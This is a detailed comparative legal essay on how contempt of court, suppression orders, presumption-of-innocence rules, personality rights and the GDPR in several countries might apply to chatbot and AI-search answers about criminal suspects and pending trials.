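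In *The Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out a damages award against a newspaper that had named a rape victim. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that the government could have guarded its own records, and that it should compensate people when it fails to. He also objected that the law made a newspaper liable automatically, even if the name was already widely known, yet didn't cover people who maliciously spread it by word of mouth. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the Court had given the victim's privacy far too little weight.

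Marshall accepted that, in "a proper case", a state might be able to hold the press liable for naming a victim. Even so, his reasoning could help AI companies. He noted that the newspaper lost no protection by turning the police report into full sentences, and a model does roughly the same when it summarises an official document. Google might make this argument about the Epstein files, since the Justice Department released the victims' details first. The survivors could reply that a private person's email address has no public significance, and that providing a link to email her goes well beyond reporting the news.

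The protection covers only truthful information, so it would not have helped with Grok's false claim about Wright. It also depends on how the publisher got the information. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected people who shared an illegally recorded phone call about a public issue, because they had played no part in the recording. A company whose system broke into a sealed court file would have a much weaker case.

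### What American judges do instead

US judges can still do a great deal about publicity, though most of what they do burdens someone. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether these measures keep trials fair.

US courts usually start by questioning potential jurors and dismissing those who have made up their minds. This can be slow. In *Irvin v. Dowd*, an earlier murder case that Burger discussed in the Nebraska ruling, the trial court called 430 people and excused 268 of them for fixed opinions about guilt. Even then, eight of the 12 jurors thought the defendant was guilty, though they said they could be impartial. The Supreme Court didn't accept their assurances and overturned the conviction. Questioning relies on jurors recognizing and admitting their own biases.

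A judge can also move the trial. In 2024 an Idaho judge sent the case of Bryan Kohberger, accused of murdering four university students, from the small county where they died to Boise, hundreds of miles away. Moving a trial makes witnesses and bereaved families travel, and takes the case away from the community that suffered the crime. It also helps less when coverage is national or when information comes from a chatbot, which gives much the same answer in Boise as in the town where the murders happened.

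Delaying a trial gives people time to forget what they read about the case. But witnesses' memories fade too, the defendant may be in jail during the wait, and a long delay can conflict with the right to a speedy trial. Delay probably works less well against search engines and language models than against newspapers, since a juror who asks about the defendant a year later can find the old stories in seconds.

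Once the trial begins, a judge can sequester the jury, which usually means housing jurors in a hotel and controlling their contact with other people. This is expensive and hard on jurors, and it does nothing about what they read before the trial. It also needs supervision. Sheppard's jurors were sequestered only while they deliberated, and even then they could phone home while bailiffs listened to one side of the call. The cheapest measure is to tell jurors to ignore what they have read and not to look anything up, but a juror may disobey without anyone finding out.

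Finally, judges can restrict what the people who know most about a case say about it. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991) that lawyers in a case have less freedom to discuss it than journalists do. The state bar had disciplined Dominic Gentile, a defence lawyer, for holding a press conference just after his client's indictment and suggesting that a police detective was the real thief. The Court held that a state may punish a lawyer for statements with a substantial likelihood of materially prejudicing a case, but it ruled for Gentile because Nevada's rule was too vague about what he could say.

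That standard closely resembles the UK test of a substantial risk of serious prejudice. The United States applies to the lawyers in a case roughly what the UK applies to everyone. The drawback is that a defendant whom the press has condemned may have nobody well informed to speak publicly for him, and the public learns less about how officials are handling the case. In the Kohberger case, a gag order on the lawyers and others involved lasted about two and a half years. A judge lifted it in July 2025, after Kohberger pleaded guilty and there was no longer a jury to protect.

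### Could a US court silence a model?

Suppose an Ohio judge orders an AI company to stop its chatbot from mentioning a defendant's confession until the jury is chosen. If the First Amendment protects the chatbot's answers, the order is a prior restraint and would very likely fail the Nebraska test. The judge would have to show that questioning jurors and moving the trial wouldn't be enough. The order would also have to work, and restricting one company's chatbot achieves little if the confession is available on a hundred websites and from every other chatbot. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in the Nebraska case that a judge may not restrain one source if publicity from others would defeat the purpose.

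A foreign suppression order would probably be harder to enforce, since US courts generally refuse to enforce foreign orders against speech that the First Amendment protects. Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content, might give the company a separate defence.

US courts have not resolved whether a language model's answers are protected speech. The best-known ruling is from May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026,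 so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

*Garcia* is weak evidence about reporting restrictions because it was one trial judge's provisional view and concerned a product that had allegedly harmed a child, not an accurate answer about a public hearing. No US court appears to have decided whether a judge may order a model provider to withhold facts about a pending trial.

The main argument against protection is that nobody at the company decided to publish the answer. Brennan wrote that decisions about what to publish are "for editors, not judges", and a chatbot has no editor in the ordinary sense. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), asking whether a platform that hands content moderation to an AI tool is still expressing a view of its own. But people at the company do choose the training data and write the rules for what the model should say.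 The users' rights may be an even better argument for protection, because they don't depend on treating the model as a speaker. Someone who asks what happened in open court wants the same information whether a reporter or a chatbot supplies it. If a court accepted that argument, the provider could probably defeat the Ohio order without proving that the answers were its own speech.

None of this requires a US company to give out a name or a criminal record. The First Amendment limits what the government can do, and a provider can adopt a stricter policy, as the Florida Star did with its policy against naming rape victims. Nebraska's press and lawyers had agreed on voluntary guidelines before the Simants case. The guidelines discouraged publishing confessions or opinions about guilt, and called for great care before publishing an accused person's criminal record. Burger doubted that reporters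 would follow such guidelines in a sensational case, because those from far away would not feel bound by local standards.

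## What do civil-law countries restrict?

A German judge who tries a robbery has usually read the defendant's criminal record before the trial begins, because it is in the case file. In civil-law countries, whose law rests mainly on written codes, professional judges decide most criminal cases, sometimes with lay people voting beside them. France still uses jurors for the most serious crimes, but they deliberate with professional judges. A newspaper that prints a suspect's record tells most of these courts nothing new, so the main reason for the UK's contempt rule is much weaker there.

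France, Germany and Italy also restrict reporting, on some points more strictly than the UK does. Much of this law protects the suspect's reputation and privacy, or the secrecy of the investigation. France's Ministère de la Justice describes the presumption of innocence as a right that belongs to the individual. Article 9 of the Declaration of 1789, which appears in the University of Nottingham's *Presumption of innocence*, treats every man as innocent until a court declares him guilty. Its drafters were worried about harsh arrests, but French law now also lets a suspect enforce the presumption against a newspaper.

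### The right not to be called guilty

Article 9-1 of the French Civil Code applies when somebody publicly presents a person, before any conviction, as guilty of something under investigation. A judge can order a correction at the publisher's expense, according to the translation in French Business Law's *Article 9-1 of the French Civil Code*. The judge can do this in fast-track proceedings, and the person can also claim damages. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, has held that the claim doesn't require bad faith. That could matter for a company whose software writes about people nobody at the company has heard of.

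French courts consider whether a publication presents guilt as settled. In 2019 Bernard Preynat, a priest facing prosecution for sexually abusing boys, tried to delay the release of *Grâce à Dieu*, François Ozon's film about his accusers, which used his real name. The courts allowed the release, partly because the film ended with a title stating that he was still presumed innocent. The Cour de cassation upheld that decision in 2021.

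So article 9-1 restricts a text's wording more than the facts it contains. A news story can describe the evidence against a man, and even his earlier convictions, as long as it doesn't conclude that he is guilty. The same story might be a serious contempt of court in London. Language models are fairly good at this kind of careful phrasing, and an instruction to write "suspected of" until a court convicts would cover many cases without a list of names. The instruction would work less well if every source the model retrieved already called the man a murderer.

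EU Directive 2016/343 requires member states to ensure that public authorities don't refer to suspects as guilty before a court has convicted them. Member states must also take steps to avoid making suspects look guilty, in court or in public, by using handcuffs or other restraints. The directive doesn't directly bind newspapers or AI companies. It may still protect suspects a little, because a chatbot is less likely to call an arrested man "the killer" if the police press release didn't.

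### Secret files and quoted documents

In France, article 11 of the Code of Criminal Procedure makes investigations secret, but the duty binds only those who take part in them, such as police officers, prosecutors, investigating judges and court-appointed experts. It doesn't bind suspects, victims or reporters, and defence lawyers have a separate duty of professional secrecy. A suspect can therefore tell a newspaper what the police asked him. The prosecutor may also release facts about the case, for example to correct a false rumour.

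French courts can still convict reporters of handling the product of someone else's breach, much as if they had bought stolen goods. They fined Stéphane Sellami, a journalist at Le Parisien, on this basis for publishing a police sketch of a suspected rapist. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2020 that the conviction didn't violate his freedom of expression.

Article 1 of France's Press Act of 1881 declares printing and bookselling free (Legifrance, *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse*, 2018), but article 38 forbids anyone to publish an indictment or other papers from a criminal case before they have come up in open court. The fine is up to €3,750.

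Germany has a similar rule with a much heavier maximum penalty. Section 353d no. 3 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who publishes official documents from a criminal case word for word, in whole or in substantial part, before a public hearing has dealt with them or the case has ended. Anyone may paraphrase them at any time. The offence dates back to a press law of 1874 and carries up to a year in prison, according to *Corte di giustizia federale (Bundesgerichtshof), sentenza del 31 luglio 2025* (2026), a research note by Italy's constitutional court, the Corte Costituzionale.

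Arne Semsrott, editor of the transparency website FragDenStaat, deliberately broke this rule. In August 2023 he posted three orders by a Munich judge authorising phone taps, searches and seizures against members of the climate group Letzte Generation ("Last Generation"). He blacked out names, birth dates and bank details, and the suspects had agreed to publication. According to Schmitz-Berndt's *Federal Court of Justice upholds conviction of journalist for publishing investigation files* (2026), he wanted the Federal Constitutional Court to review a ban he considered outdated. The Berlin court that tried him suggested dropping the case as trivial, but he refused. In October 2024 it convicted him and imposed the mildest sentence in German criminal law, a warning with a fine held in reserve.

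Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2025), upheld Semsrott's conviction in July 2025 and announced its decision the following January. It reasoned that the ban is short and covers only a document's wording, so the press can always report the contents. Semsrott's side argued that the internet had changed the basis for the rule. The judges replied that the internet strengthens the case for the ban, because the danger is greater now that anybody can publish a court document to everyone. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded nearly the opposite in the Nebraska case, where it counted the likelihood that information would get out anyway against the order.

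The ruling also suggests that civil-law countries can worry about publications influencing a court. The BGH held that section 353d mainly protects the impartiality of the people involved in a case, including professional judges and prosecutors as well as lay judges and witnesses. Protecting the suspects' privacy is a separate purpose, so Semsrott could not rely on their consent. German courts had even convicted a man for publishing parts of his own indictment, in a case that reached the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) in 2014.

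Allowing paraphrase is odd if the law's main aim is impartiality, because a lay judge who reads an accurate summary of a confession learns about as much as one who reads the transcript. The best reply is probably that an official text carries more authority, and the constitutional court has accepted gaps in the protection to keep the press mostly free.

Critics object that journalists often need to quote a court's exact words to dispute its reasoning. Carsten Janz, a reporter for the news site t-online, quoted two short passages from a ruling that a house search had been unlawful. The Hamburg courts fined him 40 daily rates, a unit based on the offender's income, according to *Danger to press freedom* by GFF, a German civil liberties group that supports both journalists. GFF took Janz's case to the Federal Constitutional Court in October 2025. Semsrott has said he will file a complaint there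 too, but his conviction is already final. A civil panel of the BGH gave their argument some support in 2023, when it doubted whether a ban that leaves no room to weigh press freedom in the individual case is always compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

Section 353d is in one way easier for a model to follow than the UK rule, because software can measure how much of an answer matches a source far more easily than it can estimate a fact's effect on a jury. A chatbot that retrieves a leaked search warrant could lawfully summarise it but might break the rule by reproducing a page. However, Janz's conviction suggests that very little can be quoted safely, and the software would still need to find out whether the document had been dealt with at a public hearing. The offence also requires intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when a company's system produces the text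 automatically.

Italy's rules are stricter on paper. Article 114 of the Code of Criminal Procedure forbids publishing even a summary of an investigation document while it is secret, which generally means until the suspect is entitled to know about it. After that, reporters may describe the contents but may not print the text until the preliminary investigation or the preliminary hearing is over. A 2017 reform exempted pretrial custody orders, which newspapers quoted heavily. A December 2024 decree removed the exemption, despite protests from journalists who called it a gag. The maximum penalty is 30 days' detention or a €258 fine, so a large newspaper might publish anyway and accept the penalty.

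The Strasbourg court has accepted rules of this sort, within limits. Its leading decision, *Bédat v. Switzerland* (2016), arose from the case of a driver who hit pedestrians in Lausanne, killing three. Someone involved in the case lost a copy of the file in a shopping centre, and a stranger took it to the magazine L'Illustré. Arnaud Bédat, a journalist there, published extracts from the driver's interviews and letters to the investigating judge. A Swiss court fined Bédat 4,000 francs.

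The Strasbourg judges upheld the fine by 15 votes to two. They considered how Bédat had got the material, what the article contained, whether it added to a public debate, how it might influence the case, how far it intruded on the driver's private life and how large the penalty was. Bédat had done nothing illegal to get the file, but he knew it was confidential, and his article was mostly a sensational portrait of the driver. Switzerland didn't have to prove that the article had affected the proceedings. In the United States, Bédat would probably have been protected because he broke no law to get the file.

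Not every ban is permissible under *Bédat*. In *Pinto Coelho v. Portugal* (2011), the court had ruled for a journalist whom Portugal punished under a broader, more automatic prohibition. The German civil panel's doubts came from that case, but the judges in Semsrott's case didn't share them.

### Names and faces

Article 35 ter of France's Press Act forbids publishing a recognisable picture of an unconvicted suspect in handcuffs without the suspect's consent, with a fine of up to €15,000. It also bans opinion polls on whether a suspect is guilty, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. In May 2011 New York police led Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then head of the International Monetary Fund, in handcuffs past photographers, three months before prosecutors dropped the charges against him. The pictures were lawful and ordinary in New York, but France's broadcasting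 regulator reminded television channels that French law restricts such images.

For children, the French rule is close to absolute. Article L13-3 of the *Code de la justice pénale des mineurs* (2026), the youth justice code, protects the identity and image of an accused minor and begins "En aucune circonstance" (in no circumstances). It does not allow a ruling like the one that let the press name the two teenagers in Warwick. A 1952 statute, reproduced by Criminocorpus, already required people who published a juvenile court's judgment to leave out even the child's initial. The Press Act separately protects child victims.

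Germany has no general statute against naming adult suspects, yet German newspapers usually print only a first name and an initial. One reason is the German Press Council's professional code, under which journalists should identify a suspect only if the public interest outweighs the suspect's own. The other is legal. German courts recognise a general right of personality, which covers a person's name, image and reputation, and a suspect can sue to enforce it. To name a suspect, a newspaper must normally have a minimum of evidence, give the suspect a chance to respond and avoid prejudging the case, and the matter must be serious enough to justify the name. Under this test, newspapers can often name a politician accused of corruption but almost never an unknown shop assistant accused of theft.

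Foreign newspapers don't follow the custom. German outlets mostly call the German suspect in the disappearance of Madeleine McCann "Christian B.", but British ones print his full surname. A chatbot that uses British articles to answer a question from Berlin will probably include the surname, and no judge has made an order that its provider could look up.

The German right can also grow stronger after a conviction, as the offender tries to return to ordinary life. In 1993 a court convicted two half-brothers of murdering the actor Walter Sedlmayr. As their release approached, they sued several media organisations, including the broadcaster Deutschlandradio, to have their names removed from old reports in online archives. Lower courts in Hamburg sided with them, but the BGH reversed them. The Strasbourg court agreed with the BGH in *M.L. and W.W. v. Germany* (2018), because accurate archives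 serve the public and a duty to review old reports might lead publishers to leave names out from the start. The court also took into account that the men had sought press coverage while trying to get a new trial.

In 2019, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favor of another murderer, who had killed two people on a yacht in 1981. Decades later, a search for his name still brought up articles from Der Spiegel's archive. The court held that the lower courts should have considered a compromise, in which the articles stay online but become harder to find by searching for his name. This works for an archive because searching for the crime is separate from searching for the man's name. It is harder to apply to a language model, which may have learned the link between the man and the crime in training and can reproduce it when asked about either. A provider could try to stop the model from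 mentioning the crime when a user asks only who the man is.

### What the GDPR adds for model providers

A suspect in Europe can also use data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Article 10 allows the processing of data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Taken literally, Article 10 would make most crime reporting unlawful, so the GDPR requires member states to create exemptions for journalism. A newspaper can usually rely on one of these exemptions, but a company whose chatbot answers questions about anybody would have more trouble showing that it is doing journalism.

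The closest guidance comes from *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered how Article 10 applies to a search engine. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. One link led to reports of an investigation into political party funding, which had since ended without a trial for the man concerned. Another led to reports that a court had jailed a man for sexually assaulting children.

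The court held that information about an investigation or trial falls within Article 10 even if no conviction follows. But Google didn't have to check every page in advance, because its duty arose when a person asked for removal. It then had to weigh that person's privacy against the public's freedom of information. Even if Google could keep a link to an outdated report, it had to arrange the results so that the overall picture reflected the current legal position, with the most recent information first.

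Suppose a chatbot tells a user that police arrested a man for fraud in 2021 but omits that prosecutors dropped the case in 2023. The statement is true, but it would probably fail a test based on the overall picture it gives. No court appears to have applied *GC* to a language model. A provider would want to rely on the part of the ruling that lets Google wait for a complaint. A complainant could reply that Google only linked to pages other people had written, whereas the provider's own system composes the answer.

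In March 2025 the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) filed the best-known GDPR complaint about a chatbot and crime with Norway's data protection authority. It did so on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record and no public role. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. The answer was almost entirely false, but it included some true details, including his home town and the number of sons he has.

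The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that isn't. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict its processing of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine. The complaint doesn't cite Article 10. Accuracy is the easier argument for Holmen, but it would do little to help a suspect whose name and arrest a chatbot had reported correctly.

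OpenAI replied that it had since added web search to the version of ChatGPT in the complaint, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. noyb said the false story no longer appeared after that change. Web search helped Holmen because the web contained no such story about him, but in New Zealand it probably gave Google the suppressed name and Grok the rumour about Wright. Web search can therefore reduce invented accusations and increase leaks.

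noyb argued that Norway's regulator should handle the complaint, because OpenAI makes its decisions in the United States and its Dublin office is mainly a sales operation, but by the end of June 2025 the Irish regulator had become the lead authority. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending, with no entry since June 2025. Many criminal trials would be over by then. Some national courts can act within days, so for a suspect awaiting trial, a claim under article 9-1 looks far more useful than a GDPR complaint, at least in France.

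### One arrest in four cities

Suppose police arrest a 16-year-old for stabbing a stranger, who survives. Someone leaks that he has confessed, and a passer-by photographs him in handcuffs. Prosecutors charge him, and he first appears before a judge, which in London is in the youth court. His trial is months away. He already has a robbery on his record.

The table gives the likely answer for a newspaper or website in each city. The New York answer is for a publisher that lawfully obtained true information. A public hearing would allow the text of the charges to be published in Paris and Berlin, but courts there normally hear cases against 16-year-olds in private, so there may never be one. Without a public hearing, the Berlin ban would end when the case does, but the French article sets no such end date.

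No city has the strictest rules on everything, so a provider couldn't solve the problem by copying one city's rules. London allows the text of the charges, with identifying details removed, but probably not the confession, while Berlin allows a paraphrase of the confession but not the text of the charges.

| May one publish... | London | New York | Paris | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his name? | No; anonymity is automatic in the youth court | Yes | No | Almost never, because of his personality rights |
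| his previous offence? | Probably not; a future juror might read it | Yes | Only if nothing identifies him and the text doesn't treat him as guilty of the stabbing | Only if nothing identifies him and the text doesn't prejudge the case |
| the reported confession? | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes | In paraphrase, on the same conditions; a leaked source adds risk | In paraphrase, on the same conditions |
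| a photograph of him in handcuffs? | Not if anyone could recognise him | Yes | Not if anyone could recognise him | Not if anyone could recognise him |
| the text of the charges? | Yes, without identifying details | Yes | Not before a public hearing | Not word for word before a public hearing or the end of the case |

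## Is a chatbot's answer a publication, and who publishes it?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a language model's answer can be contempt of court. The comparison of four cities covered newspapers and websites, which are plainly publishers. A chatbot's answer may reach only one person, and usually nobody at the provider reads it first. Whether a reporting restriction covers the answer depends on how the statute defines publication and on who counts as the publisher.

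### What counts as publishing

For strict liability, the UK's 1981 Act defines a publication as a communication "in whatever form" that is addressed to "the public at large or any section of the public". The form of a chatbot's answer raises little difficulty because it is writing, and the Law Commission thought in a 2012 consultation paper that the definition was easily wide enough for tweets, online videos and words on a website. It is harder to decide whether the answer is addressed to the public or a section of it. That question matters beyond contempt, because the 1992 Act that gives complainants in sexual offence cases lifelong anonymity uses the same phrase to describe the audience.

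New Zealand's *Contempt of Court Act 2019* defines "publish" more broadly, to include to "send to any person, by post or otherwise" and to disseminate something over the internet. The Act makes it an offence to intentionally publish information relevant to a person's trial if there is a real risk that this could make the trial unfair. The maximum fine for a company is $100,000. However, this definition applies only to the 2019 Act. The suppression orders in the Google and Grok incidents came under the Criminal Procedure Act 2011, and a court could read "publish" more narrowly there.

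Suppose a man is awaiting a jury trial for burglary, and a user privately asks a chatbot whether the man has been in trouble before. The chatbot lists three convictions. In New Zealand, sending this answer to one person counts as publishing it, though it's an offence only if it creates a real risk to the trial. In England, the answer probably isn't a publication, because the Law Commission there took the view that a message to one person, such as an email, is not addressed to a section of the public.

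An English court could disagree. In a 2012 obscenity case, the Court of Appeal held that a person who sends a message to one other person in an internet chat publishes it, but it based that decision on a different statutory definition.

If 10,000 people ask the same question and all learn about the three convictions, the provider could argue that it has sent 10,000 private messages. The best reply is probably *Sheppard*, a 2010 case about racially inflammatory material on a server in California. The prosecution could prove only that one police officer had downloaded it, but the Court of Appeal thought it enough that the material was "generally accessible to all". Similarly, the BBC's iPlayer sends programmes to one viewer at a time, on request, but the Law Commission still considered it a "programme service", whose programmes the 1981 Act expressly covers.

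The comparisons with the Californian web page and the BBC's programmes are inexact because those existed before anyone asked for them, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to each request and may word it differently every time. Still, a service that anyone can use and that reliably lists the same three convictions looks more like a website than private correspondence.

The outcome could depend on whether a court treats the answers as one publication or 10,000, because under the 1981 Act the publication itself has to create a substantial risk of serious prejudice. Suppose the area has 500,000 potential jurors, including all 10,000 people who asked the chatbot. The chance that any one answer went to a member of the eventual jury of 12 is about 1 in 42,000, but the chance that at least one of the 10,000 did is about 1 in 5. The Act's definition does not settle whether a court may add separate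 answers together.

An AI summary above search results is harder to describe as private than a chatbot's answer. Anyone who types the query may see it, including people who only wanted a list of links. The wording can change from one search to the next, but a UK court would probably still treat the summary as addressed to the public. In New Zealand, the summary falls within the statutory wording about the internet.

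A reply that a chatbot posts publicly on a social network is the easiest case. When Grok answers a question in a public thread on X, the answer is a publication under both statutes because anybody can read it, just as anybody could watch Yaxley-Lennon's livestream on Facebook.

Chatbots also avoid a timing problem that has troubled courts dealing with online archives. Suppose a newspaper posts an article in March about a man's past, and police arrest him in June. The article was lawful when it appeared, but it is still online. In *Beggs*, a Scottish case, a judge held that publication continues as long as people can read the page, and compared the website to a book that stays on sale. The Law Commission doubted this, because the newspaper has done nothing new since March.

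A chatbot provider can't easily benefit from those doubts, because its system writes a new answer in June. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) makes a similar point about American libel law, under which publication happens each time an AI program responds to a prompt. A model trained only on lawful articles can therefore still produce an unlawful answer.

### Who is the publisher?

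The 1981 Act doesn't define "publisher". Whoever wrote the words clearly counts, but the Law Commission thought the Act could be read broadly enough to cover everyone involved in creating or communicating a publication. On that reading, the publishers of a chatbot's answer could include the provider, a business that built a product on the model, the user, and the website that supplied the information.

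The most detailed English guidance comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues non-binding statements on how the law applies to new technology. Its July 2026 statement on AI covers private law, including libel, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The statement doesn't settle any question about contempt, but a court might well borrow its reasoning.

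The taskforce suggests that a person publishes a defamatory statement if they "participated in, or authorised" its publication. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a person is more likely to have done so if they check the AI's output before it goes out, or deliberately use the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. A news website that adds a chatbot to its crime pages would probably meet this test. So would a company that offers its own chatbot to the public, if a court accepts that answering users one by one is publishing to the public.

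A company that only licenses its model to the news website is less directly involved in producing the answer. Even so, *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the taskforce thinks such a company could be a publisher if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication. That could include a developer that can change the model or cut off the customer's access. The guidance also gives companies an awkward incentive not to review answers for legal problems, because doing so makes them look more like the publisher.

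A user who asks a question in private receives the answer but doesn't publish it. If the user then copies it to Facebook, that is a new publication, at least in English libel law, according to Flascher's *AI hallucinations* (2023). The same reasoning should apply to contempt. It's less clear whether a user who asks Grok for a suppressed name in a public thread has published it. The user hasn't written the name, but has prompted a public answer that is likely to contain it.

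The website that supplied the name may also have broken the restriction, if the law applies to it. This doesn't clear the provider, because several people can publish the same information.

### Does the provider pass on words or write them?

Providers have good reason to call themselves intermediaries, like social networks or search engines that host or link to what others publish. An English judge accepted this argument for search engines in 2009, holding in *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* that Google was not the publisher of defamatory extracts in its search results, because an automated process produced them and Google controlled neither the search terms nor the words on the web.

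The High Court of New Zealand was less sure in *A v Google New Zealand Ltd* (2012). A psychiatrist had sued Google's New Zealand subsidiary over search results that showed extracts from an American website defaming him. He lost because the American parent ran the search engine and the subsidiary had only forwarded his complaints. Any contempt case against an AI company's local office would face the same obstacle.

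The judge, David Abbott, still discussed whether a search engine can be a publisher, and thought it arguable. Google had chosen to show the extracts, and he worried that an exception for automated repetition would confuse the law. He suggested it might be better to treat the search engine as a publisher but let it use the defence of innocent dissemination, which protects distributors who don't know they are passing on a libel. He left the question for a case with fuller evidence. The argument that a company publishes the sentences it chooses to display is stronger when its own system composed them.

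New Zealand's 2019 Act gives intermediaries a separate defence. It protects an "online content host", meaning the person who controls the part of a website or app on which information is "posted and accessible by the user". A chatbot's provider controls its app, but "posted" suggests that somebody has put the information there, and nobody posts a chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

Whether a chatbot provider counts as a publisher or a host could decide a case. An ordinary publisher has a defence only if it could not reasonably have known about the arrest, the charge or the possibility of a jury trial. A host also has a defence if it could not reasonably have known that the material was prejudicial. Either defence requires the company to prove that it took all reasonable care, so a provider with no safeguards would probably lose even if it counted as a host.

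The Law Commission explains that UK regulations from 2002 protect some intermediaries. To be protected, a company that only transmits information must not have selected or modified it, and a company that hosts information must have got it from a user of the service. A chatbot that reads five articles and writes a paragraph doesn't fit either description well.

The US equivalent, Section 230, covers only other people's content, so it may not apply if a court considers an AI's output to be the company's own product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. The result might depend on how the model got the name. A provider's argument for protection is strongest when the chatbot quotes the name from a news site, and very weak when the model works out the name from three harmless articles, because nobody else supplied the conclusion.

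### What libel courts have decided about AI

German courts have gone furthest in treating AI answers as the provider's own words. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). Two searches about a publishing house had produced summaries saying there were signs of dubious business practices. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for hosts and search engines.

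According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the judges noted that the summaries had their own wording and structure, and that Google alone controlled the algorithms. They gave more weight to the summaries' linking the publisher to companies that none of the cited sources connected with it. Since those sources had never made the accusation, the publisher couldn't sue them, and it would have had no adequate remedy if Google only had to remove obvious violations. Google had argued that users know they should check AI answers, but the judges replied that a casual reader may take a self-contained statement at face value.

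The Munich ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. But other German courts have reached similar conclusions on different legal grounds. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a September 2025 Hamburg ruling that applied personality rights to a fabrication by the chatbot Grok. A court in Hamm relied on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, the BGH, which may therefore consider the question soon.

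American courts have focused more on fault and harm. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that the company was at fault. Other courts may give such warnings less weight, because American libel law has long allowed claims over damaging statements even when it is evident they might be false, as the UK Human Rights Blog points out.

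Robby Starbuck, who settled his earlier chatbot suit, is also suing Google over false statements by its AI. In July 2026 Google failed to get the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

These rulings are only a rough guide to reporting restrictions, because libel concerns false statements and suppression orders usually restrict true ones. Suppose an AI Overview correctly repeats a suppressed name from a foreign newspaper. The Munich court's points about wording and control would still apply, but not its point about invention. The court also thought that Google could have checked its summaries against their sources, but in this case the check would only confirm that the name was right.

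The reader's disbelief also matters less for reporting restrictions than for libel. An English libel claimant must show serious harm, which may be difficult if only a few people saw the answer and they knew it might be wrong (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). But a user who doubts a chatbot's answer about a rape complainant's identity has still learned her name and can easily check it, so a warning that "AI can make mistakes" does not protect the complainant.

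In other ways, contempt is harder to prove than libel. A libel needs to reach only one person besides its target, whereas the 1981 Act requires a communication to the public. Contempt also carries criminal penalties and must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. An English court could therefore find that a provider published a libel in a private answer, but that the same answer was not contempt.

### Whose knowledge counts when nobody read the answer?

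Even under the UK's strict liability rule, the publisher must have intended to publish. The Law Commission saw two ways to read this requirement. A court might ask only whether the company meant to send material out, whatever it contained, and a provider that opens a chatbot to the public clearly does. Or a court might ask whether the company meant to publish that particular material and knew what it said. A provider would often avoid liability on that reading, because no employee would have known about the answer. The main authority is an 1899 case about a man who handed over a document without knowing what was in it, and the Commission didn't find it very helpful.

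The same problem arises in other areas of law. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a company whose AI system writes to investors without human checks. The system learns that false statements attract more money and starts making them. For certain crimes, the prosecution must show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about it. The AI isn't a legal person, so its "knowledge" is irrelevant, and a company is generally liable only through the acts and state of mind of a human in the company. Nobody at this company knew about any particular statement, and recklessness might also be hard to prove if the system had seemed reliable.

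The Law Commission calls this kind of result a liability gap, meaning that nobody is legally responsible for what an AI system has done. It doesn't assume that every gap needs filling, because there is already plenty of harm for which nobody is legally liable.

The gap is probably smaller for prejudicial chatbot answers than in the investor example. If a court asks only whether the provider meant to send out answers, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that anybody knew about the case. Instead, the provider has to prove the defence of innocent publication. That would be difficult if the answer began, "Police arrested him on Tuesday," because the provider's system had found the arrest even if no employee had heard of it. The awareness test proposed for England and Wales would shift this burden to the prosecution and so widen the gap for unread answers.

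New Zealand's offence has a similar ambiguity, because the prosecution must show that the company "intentionally" published information. A company could say that it intended to run a chatbot but not to reveal a burglar's record. If a court accepted that, a company might lower its risk of conviction by having its staff review fewer answers. A judge might read "intentionally" more broadly to avoid this perverse result.

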